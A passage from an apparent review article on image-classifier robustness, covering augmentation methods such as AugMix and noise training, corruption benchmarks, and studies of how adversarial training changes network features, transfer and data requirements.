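Each $c_i$ is a chain of one to three random edits, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. The random weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A picture of a dog might be 40% original and 60% a blend of a tilted copy, a shifted copy and a copy with fewer colours. Blending adds variety while keeping the result close to the original, whereas a long chain of edits can make a picture unrecognisable. Hendrycks and colleagues left out edits that match the test corruptions.

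AugMix also changes the training objective. It makes two mixed copies of each picture and penalises the network when its class probabilities for the original ($p$) and the copies ($p_1$ and $p_2$) disagree:

$$L(p,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three sets of probabilities are the same. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C came from the mixed images, which alone cut the error from 26.9% to 13.1%. Adding the penalty cut it further to 11.2%.

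AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4, again measured relative to AlexNet's. The network's error on uncorrupted images also fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

### Training on noise

Several earlier studies had found that training on noise did little to make classifiers robust to other corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues showed in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that the benefit depends heavily on the strength of the noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding noise to half the images in each batch. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

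This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of the 15 corruptions are themselves noise, and on the other 12 accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 47.1%. These averages imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from about 27% to 59%.

Rusak and colleagues then trained a second, small network to generate the noise that caused the classifier to make the most errors, and trained the classifier on that noise. When the noise could form small clumps, accuracy was 50.4% across all corruptions but 47.0% with the noise corruptions excluded, and the latter was no better than with ordinary noise. The AugMix network in the same comparison had 48.3% overall and 50.4% with the noise corruptions excluded. Noise training therefore did better on the noise corruptions and AugMix did better on the others, a difference that is hard to see in the overall averages.

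Noise training gave only slight protection against adversarial attacks. At an L-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level, the noise-trained network was 28.1% accurate, compared with 18.1% for a standard network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. This agrees with Rajput and colleagues' theory about random noise.

These ImageNet-C results were among the best of 2019 and 2020 but have since been surpassed. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a corruption error of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, slightly better than AugMix's 68.4. Their own method lowers ConvNeXt's error from 53.6 to 50.7. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reach 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by adding stylised synthetic pictures to standard augmentation, compared with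 89.1% for the best AugMix network.

### Corruptions unlike the training ones

A test can be unfair even when its corruptions are left out of training, because the training images may resemble them. In *AugMix*-style blending, for example, two overlaid, shifted copies of a picture look much like motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports that networks trained on blended shifts and rotations were much more robust to motion blur, while training on blended colour edits gave no gain.

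To measure such resemblances, they recorded how each edit changes the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, averaged over many pictures. If $f(a)$ is that change for a training edit $a$, and $f(c)$ the change for a corruption $c$, the distance between an augmentation scheme and a type of corruption is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where $A$ is a large sample of training edits. The formula uses the closest edit, not the average one, because a few similar pictures are enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy pictures was almost zero.

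They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic edits. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They then built ten new ImageNet corruptions that were as far as possible from the old ones but equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives the error in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
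| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylised pictures added | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Noise in random patches | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Rusak and colleagues' generated noise | 48.8 | 53.9 |

The advantage from adding noise in patches fell from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix kept 5.3 of its 8.9 points. Five other robust models that didn't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Broad mixtures probably transfer better because they are more likely to include something similar to the new corruptions.

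Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment in their paper's appendix. They trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10 corruptions they could reproduce, then tested each network on the missing one. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 94.5%, presumably because the training images included other kinds of blur. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

It is hard to say which distortions are unfamiliar to the largest current models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that collections of pictures from the web already contain plenty of blur and compression, so a high ImageNet-C score may only mean that a model has trained on similar images. They made six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from bent vertical lines, and the best of 58 models matched or beat the best human volunteers overall. Varied pretraining therefore seems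 to help with new kinds of damage. They also fine-tuned one model on the six distortions, which raised its accuracy on the vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. They suspect the model relied on "spurious" features that people wouldn't use, but they didn't test this.

### Adversarial training against common corruptions

Results differ on whether adversarial training helps classifiers handle ordinary image damage, such as noise and blur. Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ten percentage points below a standard ResNet-50.

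Much of the disagreement comes from the attack budget. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. Standard training gave about 74.6% accuracy on corrupted images. An L-infinity budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%, but the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%. Large budgets lower clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it, so the network that best resists attacks is not the best one for corruptions.

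The table shows their results with budgets and noise levels chosen to suit the corruptions. ImageNet-100 is a subset with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.7 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| Noise on every picture | 80.5 | 46.7 |
| Noise on half the pictures | 85.0 | 55.2 |
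| AugMix with its penalty | 88.6 | 59.3 |

On the larger pictures, adversarial training gained less than a point, while AugMix gained almost 12. Kireev and colleagues also combined AugMix with a method that perturbs both the picture and the network's hidden layers, and this raised the last row to 89.6% and 61.1%. So adversarial training may be more useful when added to varied pictures than when used instead of them.

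Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions nearly always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. With $\sigma=0.05$ on CIFAR-10, that is about 2.8, so a network trained only on noisy images is never trained on anything much closer to the original. Kireev and colleagues found that such a network had its lowest loss at almost exactly the training noise level and did worse with less noise. Leaving half the images clean mostly fixed this. Adversarial training didn't have the problem, because it searches for the worst change of any size up to a set limit.

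They chose the budgets using the test corruptions, then checked that a separate validation set led to the same choices. This check is only partly reassuring, because Mintun and colleagues note that the benchmark's validation corruptions resemble its test corruptions.

### A vision transformer fine-tuned on blur or noise

Most of these studies measure accuracy and infer from it what changed inside the network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also examines the network's internal workings. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them over a series of layers. A separate summary token collects the information that the final classifier uses. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, each on 10,000 images with one of three levels of Gaussian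 blur or one of three levels of Gaussian noise.

They call this adversarial training, but it is data augmentation in the sense used here because the blur and noise don't depend on the network.

The table gives their results on 1,000 new blurred pictures. "Top five" means that the correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Correct | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
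| Original | 0.649 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuned on weak blur | 0.725 | 0.905 |
| Fine-tuned on medium blur | 0.744 | 0.922 |
| Fine-tuned on strong blur | 0.753 | 0.929 |

With 1,000 pictures, the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, but the ten-point gain over the original network could not. Fine-tuning on noise also helped with new noisy pictures. Fine-tuning on either blur or noise hardly changed accuracy on the other, or on undamaged pictures.

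This doesn't necessarily contradict Rusak and colleagues, whose noise-trained network also improved on other corruptions. They tuned the noise level for that purpose, kept half the images clean and used a different kind of network. Gao and colleagues also tested transfer only between blur and noise, which damage an image in very different ways.

To find how early the network's prediction settles, the researchers applied its final classifier to the summary token after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. After fine-tuning, the correct class ranked first in earlier layers, and this shift was clearer for blur than for noise. The average included only images for which the correct class ranked first at some layer. If a fine-tuned network classifies more of the hard images correctly, its average covers a different set of images, which makes the size of the shift hard to judge. The spread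 of attention over the image also changed, again more for blur.

They then looked for changes in the features themselves with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for something recognisable, such as fur or a wheel. One of the two versions they trained minimises

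$$\lVert x-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\mathrm{Enc}$ turns it into dictionary entries, and $\mathrm{Dec}$ turns those entries back into activations. The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries at or near zero.

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on the next-to-last layer of each network. They then compared the autoencoder values for a sharp picture with those for its blurred copy, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The spread of similarities was almost the same before and after fine-tuning on strong blur. They conclude that the accuracy gain may not depend on a fundamental change in what the network represents.

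That may be right, but the measurement can't establish it, because it compares sharp and blurred pictures within each network, not one network's features with the other's. If fine-tuning had replaced every feature with a new one that reacted to blur in the same way, the similarities would have been identical. The comparison also covers only one layer and uses the picture's patches, whereas the classifier reads the summary token. A small change in that token could correct many answers.

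### Better scores and better features

Training from scratch seems to have a clearer effect on features. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) trained an AlexNet on 16 broad classes, blurring a random half of the pictures in each batch. The network recognised pictures across a wide range of blur about as well as people did, although all the blurred training pictures had the same level of blur. The researchers also trained a network on only sharp or only blurred pictures of one class, and on both kinds for the other classes. Its tolerance of blur carried over to that class, which suggests that it had learned features common to sharp and blurred pictures instead of memorising what blurred examples look like.

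Those features weren't especially human-like. Preference for texture fell only slightly, and accuracy didn't improve on pictures with alternate squares greyed out, which people recognise well by using the overall arrangement. The order of training also mattered. A network trained first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones gained almost no tolerance of blur, much as further training on ordinary photographs undid the effect of stylised ones.

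Yang and colleagues measure robust features directly, but they define them differently from Ilyas and colleagues. For them, a feature is robust if its value changes little when the picture is corrupted, relative to the change in the picture:

$$\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}<\gamma$$

Here $h(x)$ is the corrupted image, and $z$ and $\hat z$ are the feature's values before and after corruption. The test doesn't use the label, so a feature that always gives the same value would count as perfectly robust even though it is useless. In a ResNet-18, the share of features that pass this test falls from layer to layer.

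To test whether stability matters, the researchers kept the more stable half of the features in the first stage, switched off the rest and fitted a new linear classifier on clean images. Accuracy dropped less under corruption than when they kept the other half. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the features and measured the result. But they used features the network already had, so the experiment doesn't show that augmentation creates additional stable features.

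A higher corruption score can therefore come from new features or from better use of old ones. Mummadi and colleagues made a network much better at recognising blurred pictures without changing its filters, so brief fine-tuning like that of Gao and colleagues may also work by making better use of old features. The mixed training of Yoshihara and colleagues provides stronger evidence of new features, though only for blur. The scores in both cases are not evidence that the features would withstand an attack, and there is reason to doubt that they would, because the noise-trained network failed on most images at a quarter of a colour level.

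## What adversarial training changes inside a model

Ilyas and colleagues treated an adversarially trained network's features as the robust ones when they built their robust-features dataset, so the rebuilt images can be no better than those features. Researchers have studied such features by examining networks' gradients, reconstructions and weights, and by testing the networks on altered photographs and new tasks. They found differences between robust and standard networks in every case, but these differences aren't necessarily what makes a network robust.

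### Images of the gradient

PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and researchers can display that gradient as a picture. A strong value at a pixel means that a small change there would greatly affect the loss. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared these pictures for standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The only processing was rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. The standard networks' pictures looked like noise, while the robust networks' pictures followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

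PGD attacks with budgets much larger than those used in training produced a noisy version of the original picture when run against a standard network, but often produced an image that a person could take for a member of another class when run against a robust one. This is some evidence that the robust networks' gradients weren't just hidden, since following a hidden gradient would be unlikely to lead to a convincing picture of the wrong class.

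A gradient describes only very small changes to one image, and here the researchers judged the pictures by eye. Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments "only exploratory". *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) instead measures how closely each gradient matches an independent estimate of the direction that makes an image more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. On small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust networks had lower accuracy and less natural gradients, so a clear gradient picture is a poor guide to how robust a network is.

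The effect of adversarial training also depends on the type of attack. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) made gradient maps by averaging over 100 noisy copies of each image. Networks trained against PGD gave sparse maps that mostly traced outlines. A network trained against attacks that slightly bend the image did not show the same change, and it resisted PGD no better than a standard network.

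### Reconstructing an image from its representation

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) examined a network using nearly the same procedure as the one that produced the rebuilt training sets. They adjusted the pixels of an unrelated starting image until its representation, the numbers in the layer before the last, was as close as possible to that of a target image. If the finished image resembles the target, the representation must hold much of the target's visible content. But if it still resembles the starting image, two images that look completely different to a person have nearly identical representations.

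With a robust ResNet-50, the resulting images resembled the target whatever the starting image. The images from a standard ResNet-50 often looked more like the starting image, even though their representations closely matched the target's.

Part of this follows directly from adversarial training, which penalises a network whose output changes a lot when the pixels change slightly, so a small change shouldn't turn one representation into another. But when Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the image could change, they couldn't closely match the target's representation in the robust network until the limit was much larger than the one used in training. The reconstructions also worked for photographs of classes that were not in the training set, so the robust network had learned more than a few patterns specific to its own classes.

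Researchers also examined features one at a time by adjusting an image to raise a single number in the network's representation of it. In the robust network, this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and raising the same number produced the same pattern from different starting images. The test photographs with the highest values for that number also contained the pattern. In the standard network, the results were mostly meaningless to people. Earlier researchers had made clearer pictures from standard networks by adding rules about what natural images look like, but those rules make it hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the network or from the rules themselves.

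Reconstruction measures what information a representation holds, not how much the last layer relies on each part of it to choose a class. A robust network could therefore represent a dog's legs clearly and still classify the dog mostly by its head.

### Asking people to name the reconstructions

Whether a reconstruction looks like its target is partly a matter of opinion. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured this by asking people to sort reconstructions into 16 categories. To make each reconstruction, the researchers adjusted random noise until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a photograph. They kept it only if the match was far closer than between two random photographs and the network gave the reconstruction and the photograph the same class.

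For all ten standard networks that Feather and colleagues tested, people recognised fewer images the deeper the matched layer was. At the last layers, people did little better than the 6% expected from guessing, although the networks still recognised the images. Every version of adversarial training that the researchers tried made the images more recognisable, but images matched at late layers remained much harder to recognise than photographs.

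In their control experiments, training with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not give the same benefit, and neither did training on Stylized-ImageNet, although it makes networks rely more on shape. Training on images with added noise or replaced textures therefore doesn't seem to be a substitute for adversarial training here. Adding a preference for smooth images during reconstruction helped with a standard network, but less than adversarial training did.

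Another recent comparison finds that a large gap remains between robust networks and people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the images that a network assigns to a class. The overlap was about what chance would give for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

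### Texture and shape

Zhang and Zhu tested robust networks on photographs altered to weaken either texture or shape. All their networks were ResNet-18s, and those for the larger pictures started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, they also included an underfitted standard network with similarly low accuracy.

The table shows results in per cent for Caltech-256, a collection of 257 object categories. The attack is PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives each network's accuracy on restyled copies of the pictures it had classified correctly.

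| Training | No attack | Under attack | Restyled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 79.1 | 1.7 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 72.2 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.4 | 31.2 | 19.8 |

The adversarially trained networks did better on restyled pictures, and the underfitted network did worse, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the difference. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, accuracy on restyled pictures rose from 7.3% to between 18% and 21% for networks trained against L-infinity PGD attacks. The improvement hardly depended on the perturbation size allowed in training. A network trained at 1/255 had almost no robustness to attacks at 8/255 but did slightly better on restyled pictures than the network trained at 8/255.

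Zhang and Zhu also pushed every colour value towards 0 or 1, which removes much of the texture but keeps the outlines. For a colour value $v$ between 0 and 1, the new value is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sgn}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

where a larger $p$ has a stronger effect. With $p=8$, a value of 0.7 becomes about 0.9. Robust networks lost less accuracy than standard ones as $p$ increased. In the opposite test, which cut pictures into squares and shuffled them, the robust networks mostly lost more.

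When the researchers removed high frequencies from the images, a robust network still classified 71.1% of those it had previously got right, compared with 15.8% for a standard network. When they kept only the high frequencies, the robust network managed 3.6% and the standard network 16.5%. This agrees with the frequency account of noise training, but blurred outlines and blobs of colour are both low-frequency, so filtering by frequency can't separate shape from colour.

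*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that robust networks favour shape over texture when the two conflict, yet have more units that respond to textures than standard networks do. Adversarial training can evidently increase the number of units that detect texture while making the network rely less on texture to classify such images.

### Differences in the weights

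Unlike all these methods, examining a network's weights doesn't depend on which test images the researchers choose. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper collected 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard and compared them with standard models of the same 13 designs. They examined only the filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels, of which the robust models had more than 600 million.

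Any such filter is a list of nine numbers, so it can be written as a weighted sum of nine basic patterns. The researchers chose the patterns so that the first accounts for as much of the variation among filters as possible, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first pattern accounted for 67% of the variation among the standard models' filters but only 39% among the robust models' filters, so the robust filters were more varied. The robust models also had fewer filters close to zero.

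The differences were generally small in the early and middle layers and grew towards the end of the network. In the last layers, many standard filters only blurred their input, while the robust ones had more complex structure. The first layer was an exception and also differed strongly. Many of its filters in robust models added up the colour channels at one point. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, together with the activation function that follows them, remove small perturbations by setting weak signals to zero. Pictures of the activations in one robust network support this explanation, which also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, in which a robust network has to ignore small inputs.

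The difference between robust and standard filters shrank on harder datasets and almost disappeared on ImageNet. On the researchers' measure of divergence, it was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. Standard ImageNet models already had varied filters but weren't robust, so varied filters alone don't make a model robust. One possible reason for the shrinking difference is that CIFAR-10 is too easy to require all of a large network's filters, and adversarial training makes the network use more of them. The comparison can't confirm this, because the ImageNet models also had far fewer of these filters, averaging 2 million compared with 9 million.

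### Adapting to new tasks

A more practical test of features is whether they are useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted standard and robust ImageNet networks to 12 other image datasets. They either fitted a new last layer on fixed features or retrained the whole network. The table gives clean accuracy, in per cent, on five of the datasets.

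| New task | New last layer, standard | New last layer, robust | Whole network, standard | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

When only a new last layer was trained, the robust networks did at least slightly better than standard ones on all 12 datasets. Retraining the whole network shrank the advantage, probably because standard features can then adapt to the task too. Robust networks were also better starting points for finding and outlining objects in pictures.

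The robust networks transferred better than standard ones, which is surprising because they were less accurate on ImageNet, and higher ImageNet accuracy usually goes with better transfer. One robust network with 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 after retraining, while a standard network with 77.3% on ImageNet reached 97.5%. Salman and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness each help separately. When they held the training budget fixed and varied the network design, the more accurate robust networks transferred better.

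The best L2 training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. The researchers had to enlarge the tiny CIFAR images to ImageNet size, which left them without fine detail. When they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to the same tiny size and enlarged them again, the budget had almost the same effect on every dataset. The very large gains on CIFAR may therefore be due more to blurry images than to a general benefit of robust features.

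On every dataset in that comparison, robust networks also transferred better than networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Replacing texture in the training images didn't reproduce the benefit of adversarial training, just as it hadn't when people tried to name the reconstructions. Salman and colleagues don't determine why robust features transfer well. They measured accuracy only on unattacked images, so their results don't show whether the adapted networks stayed robust.

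### Robust features made of fragile parts

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, argues that many robust and fragile features overlap. If so, a network may not be able to keep the robust ones and simply drop the rest. Some fragile features may respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to the visible object, but others respond to a small piece of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

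They looked for features that respond to such pieces by testing networks on images rebuilt to keep only robust features. The networks had been trained on relabelled images, where mostly fragile features predict the label. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks should have done no better than chance.

With randomly chosen labels, the CIFAR-10 network scored 21% to 23% on images rebuilt with adversarially trained networks, compared with 10% for guessing. Goh's leakage might explain some of that, so Springer and colleagues also used fixed relabelling, which makes robust features point to the wrong class. Accuracy was then only 11% to 14%. The evidence is stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the network scored 22% to 24% with fixed relabelling, compared with 11% for guessing.

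Another possible explanation is that the rebuilding procedure added some fragile patterns of the target class. The test can't easily distinguish this from real overlap.

A made-up example shows why real overlap would make it hard to delete only the fragile features. Suppose a cat's face has ten small parts and an attacker can hide or fake any three of them. A network that checks only two parts is easy to fool. A network that checks all ten and labels the picture "cat" if it finds at least six is robust, because an attack leaves at least seven parts on a cat and adds at most three to a picture without a cat. Both networks use the same kind of part, and each part is fragile by itself, so deleting everything fragile would also remove the parts the robust network needs.

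Training the first network on clear pictures of whole faces wouldn't make it robust either, because any two parts of the face are enough to classify each picture correctly. It would need pictures with some parts missing or misleading, such as those an attacker supplies during adversarial training.

### How far an attack moves a representation

Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack changed the network's answer. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) also measured how far the attack moved the image's representation, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits. Three were trained without attacks, and each of the other 45 was trained with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets.

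The attacks all follow the gradient $g$ but scale it differently:

$$\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g),\qquad \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_\infty}$$

The sign attack moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$, or as far as the pixel range allows. The attack in the last formula, which the researchers call L-infinity, does this only to the pixels with the largest gradient.

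The L-infinity networks lost the least accuracy when each network faced the attack it had trained on. But across all three attacks, their representations moved further than any other defended network's at the medium, high and highest budgets. For these networks at the highest budget, only 30% of attacked images still had their clean version among the ten nearest clean images. The defences ranked in the opposite order on stability as on accuracy, and the networks trained on the sign attack had the most stable representations.

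Much of this reversal comes from unequal tests. At one budget, the sign attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23 points and the L-infinity attack lowered it by 5.5, so the L-infinity networks had an easier test. When every network faced the sign attack at the highest budget, accuracy fell by 72 points for the L-infinity network and 33 points for the network trained on the sign attack. This matches the ranking by stability.

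Even in that fairer comparison, stability and accuracy did not improve in proportion. Compared with no defence, L-infinity training added about 55% as much stability as training on the sign attack, but protected only about 25% as much accuracy. Ismalej and colleagues measured these distances after compressing the representations to three dimensions, and they acknowledge that small networks and single-step attacks limit what the results can show. For now, the main lesson is that a defence's score on the attack it was trained on is a poor basis for comparison.

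### Required changes and side effects

Some change in a network's features does seem necessary for robustness. Tsipras and colleagues analysed data much like the two-feature example, but with many faint features in place of the single fragile one. The strong feature is right in a share $p$ of images. They proved that if a classifier makes errors on at most a share $\delta$ of clean images, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

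With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean images is at most 19% accurate under attack. An attacked cat whose strong feature is right looks just like an ordinary non-cat whose strong feature is wrong. To be 99% accurate, the classifier must label most of those non-cats correctly, so it mislabels most of the attacked cats. A robust classifier for this data has to ignore the faint features and accept 95% accuracy.

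A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens showed something similar. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels only weakly related to the label. Standard training also produced a robust classifier when it could use only the more strongly related pixels. Restricting the input was enough in this case, but each feature was a single pixel that the researchers could delete. Results from toy networks are consistent with these findings. In Elimadi's experiment, adversarial training dropped exactly the fragile features, and Gorton and Lewis found that it reduced superposition.

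It is much less clear that robustness requires features to look natural to people. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and how well people recognised the matched images. Most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate comparison of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. They conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes the images more recognisable. With only 25 networks, a true correlation of around 0.6 would also be plausible, so this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence for that conclusion.

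Their other comparison is more convincing. They made two versions of AlexNet more robust without adversarial training. One smoothed signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and added noise during training. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the matched images much better for the version with smoothing.

Adversarial training changes a network's features even at budgets too small to give much protection, as in Zhang and Zhu's network trained at 1/255. Springer and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on images rebuilt with other networks. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the source network was also standard, 79.9% when the source had trained at an L2 budget of 1/16, and 69.2% when it had trained at the usual budget of 0.5. A little adversarial training therefore seems to favour features that many networks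 share, and more of it seems to remove some of them.

In a matched test on a language model, different kinds of change also did not always occur together. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) found that adversarial training reduced the number of sparse-autoencoder features active in one task by 26%. The set of connections needed to reproduce the model's behaviour was also smaller, but only when the reproduction had to be at least 90% faithful.

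The evidence suggests that a robust network has to rely less on fragile patterns, while recognisable reconstructions, a preference for shape and varied filters are at least partly side effects. Researchers can test this by producing one of these properties directly and measuring robustness. Training on stylised pictures produced a preference for shape but gave almost no protection against attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper propose adding a term to the loss that rewards varied filters, but they haven't tested whether it makes a network more robust.

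## How much comes from the images and how much from the training objective

Retraining on chosen images changes the data, while adversarial training changes the objective. To find out how much each change contributes, researchers have added many images to both kinds of training and tried new objectives on unchanged images.

### The same extra images under two objectives

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They started with CIFAR-10, a small labelled part of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. They used a classifier to pick another 500,000 images from the collection that seemed to belong to CIFAR-10's ten classes, leaving out any close to test images. A network with standard training then labelled the new images.

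Standard training on all 550,000 images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under PGD at 8/255, so using eleven times as many images gave the standard network no protection at this perturbation size. Training on the same images with a robust objective gave 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under the same attack.

The robust objective was TRADES:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

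Here $x'$ is any image within the budget around $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the network's class probabilities for the two images differ. The second term doesn't use the label, so an unlabelled image is nearly as useful as a labelled one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under attack at 4/255. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

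On CIFAR-10, training with the extra pictures gave accuracy under PGD about 7 points higher than TRADES had achieved with the original 50,000. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists 59.5% for Carmon and colleagues' network and 53.1% for the original TRADES network, which has a slightly different design. The first 100,000 extra pictures gave roughly half the gain, although the researchers had trouble tuning the training for each amount and don't rely much on the trend. Robustness still improved noticeably when half of the extra pictures were random images from the collection.

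Carmon and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that didn't depend on attacks. They trained a network to give stable answers under random noise, then classified each test image by a vote over many noisy copies. This method allows a mathematical guarantee that no attack up to a certain size can change the result. The extra images raised guaranteed accuracy at size 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, so the benefit isn't just a result of testing with weak attacks.

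### Why robust learning needs more images

An adversarially trained network can be robust on its training images but much less robust on new ones. In Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues' *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a network correctly classified all the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

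They explained this with a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The clouds are centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, and each feature has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A simple classifier averages the training images, after reversing the sign of those labelled −1, and uses the average as its weights:

$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i,\qquad \text{prediction}=\mathrm{sgn}\,\langle\hat w,x\rangle$$

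If $\sigma$ is no more than a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single training image is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ of up to 1/4, the number of images that suffices grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. A better learning method wouldn't reduce this number much, because Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ images, any method has an expected error under attack of almost one half.

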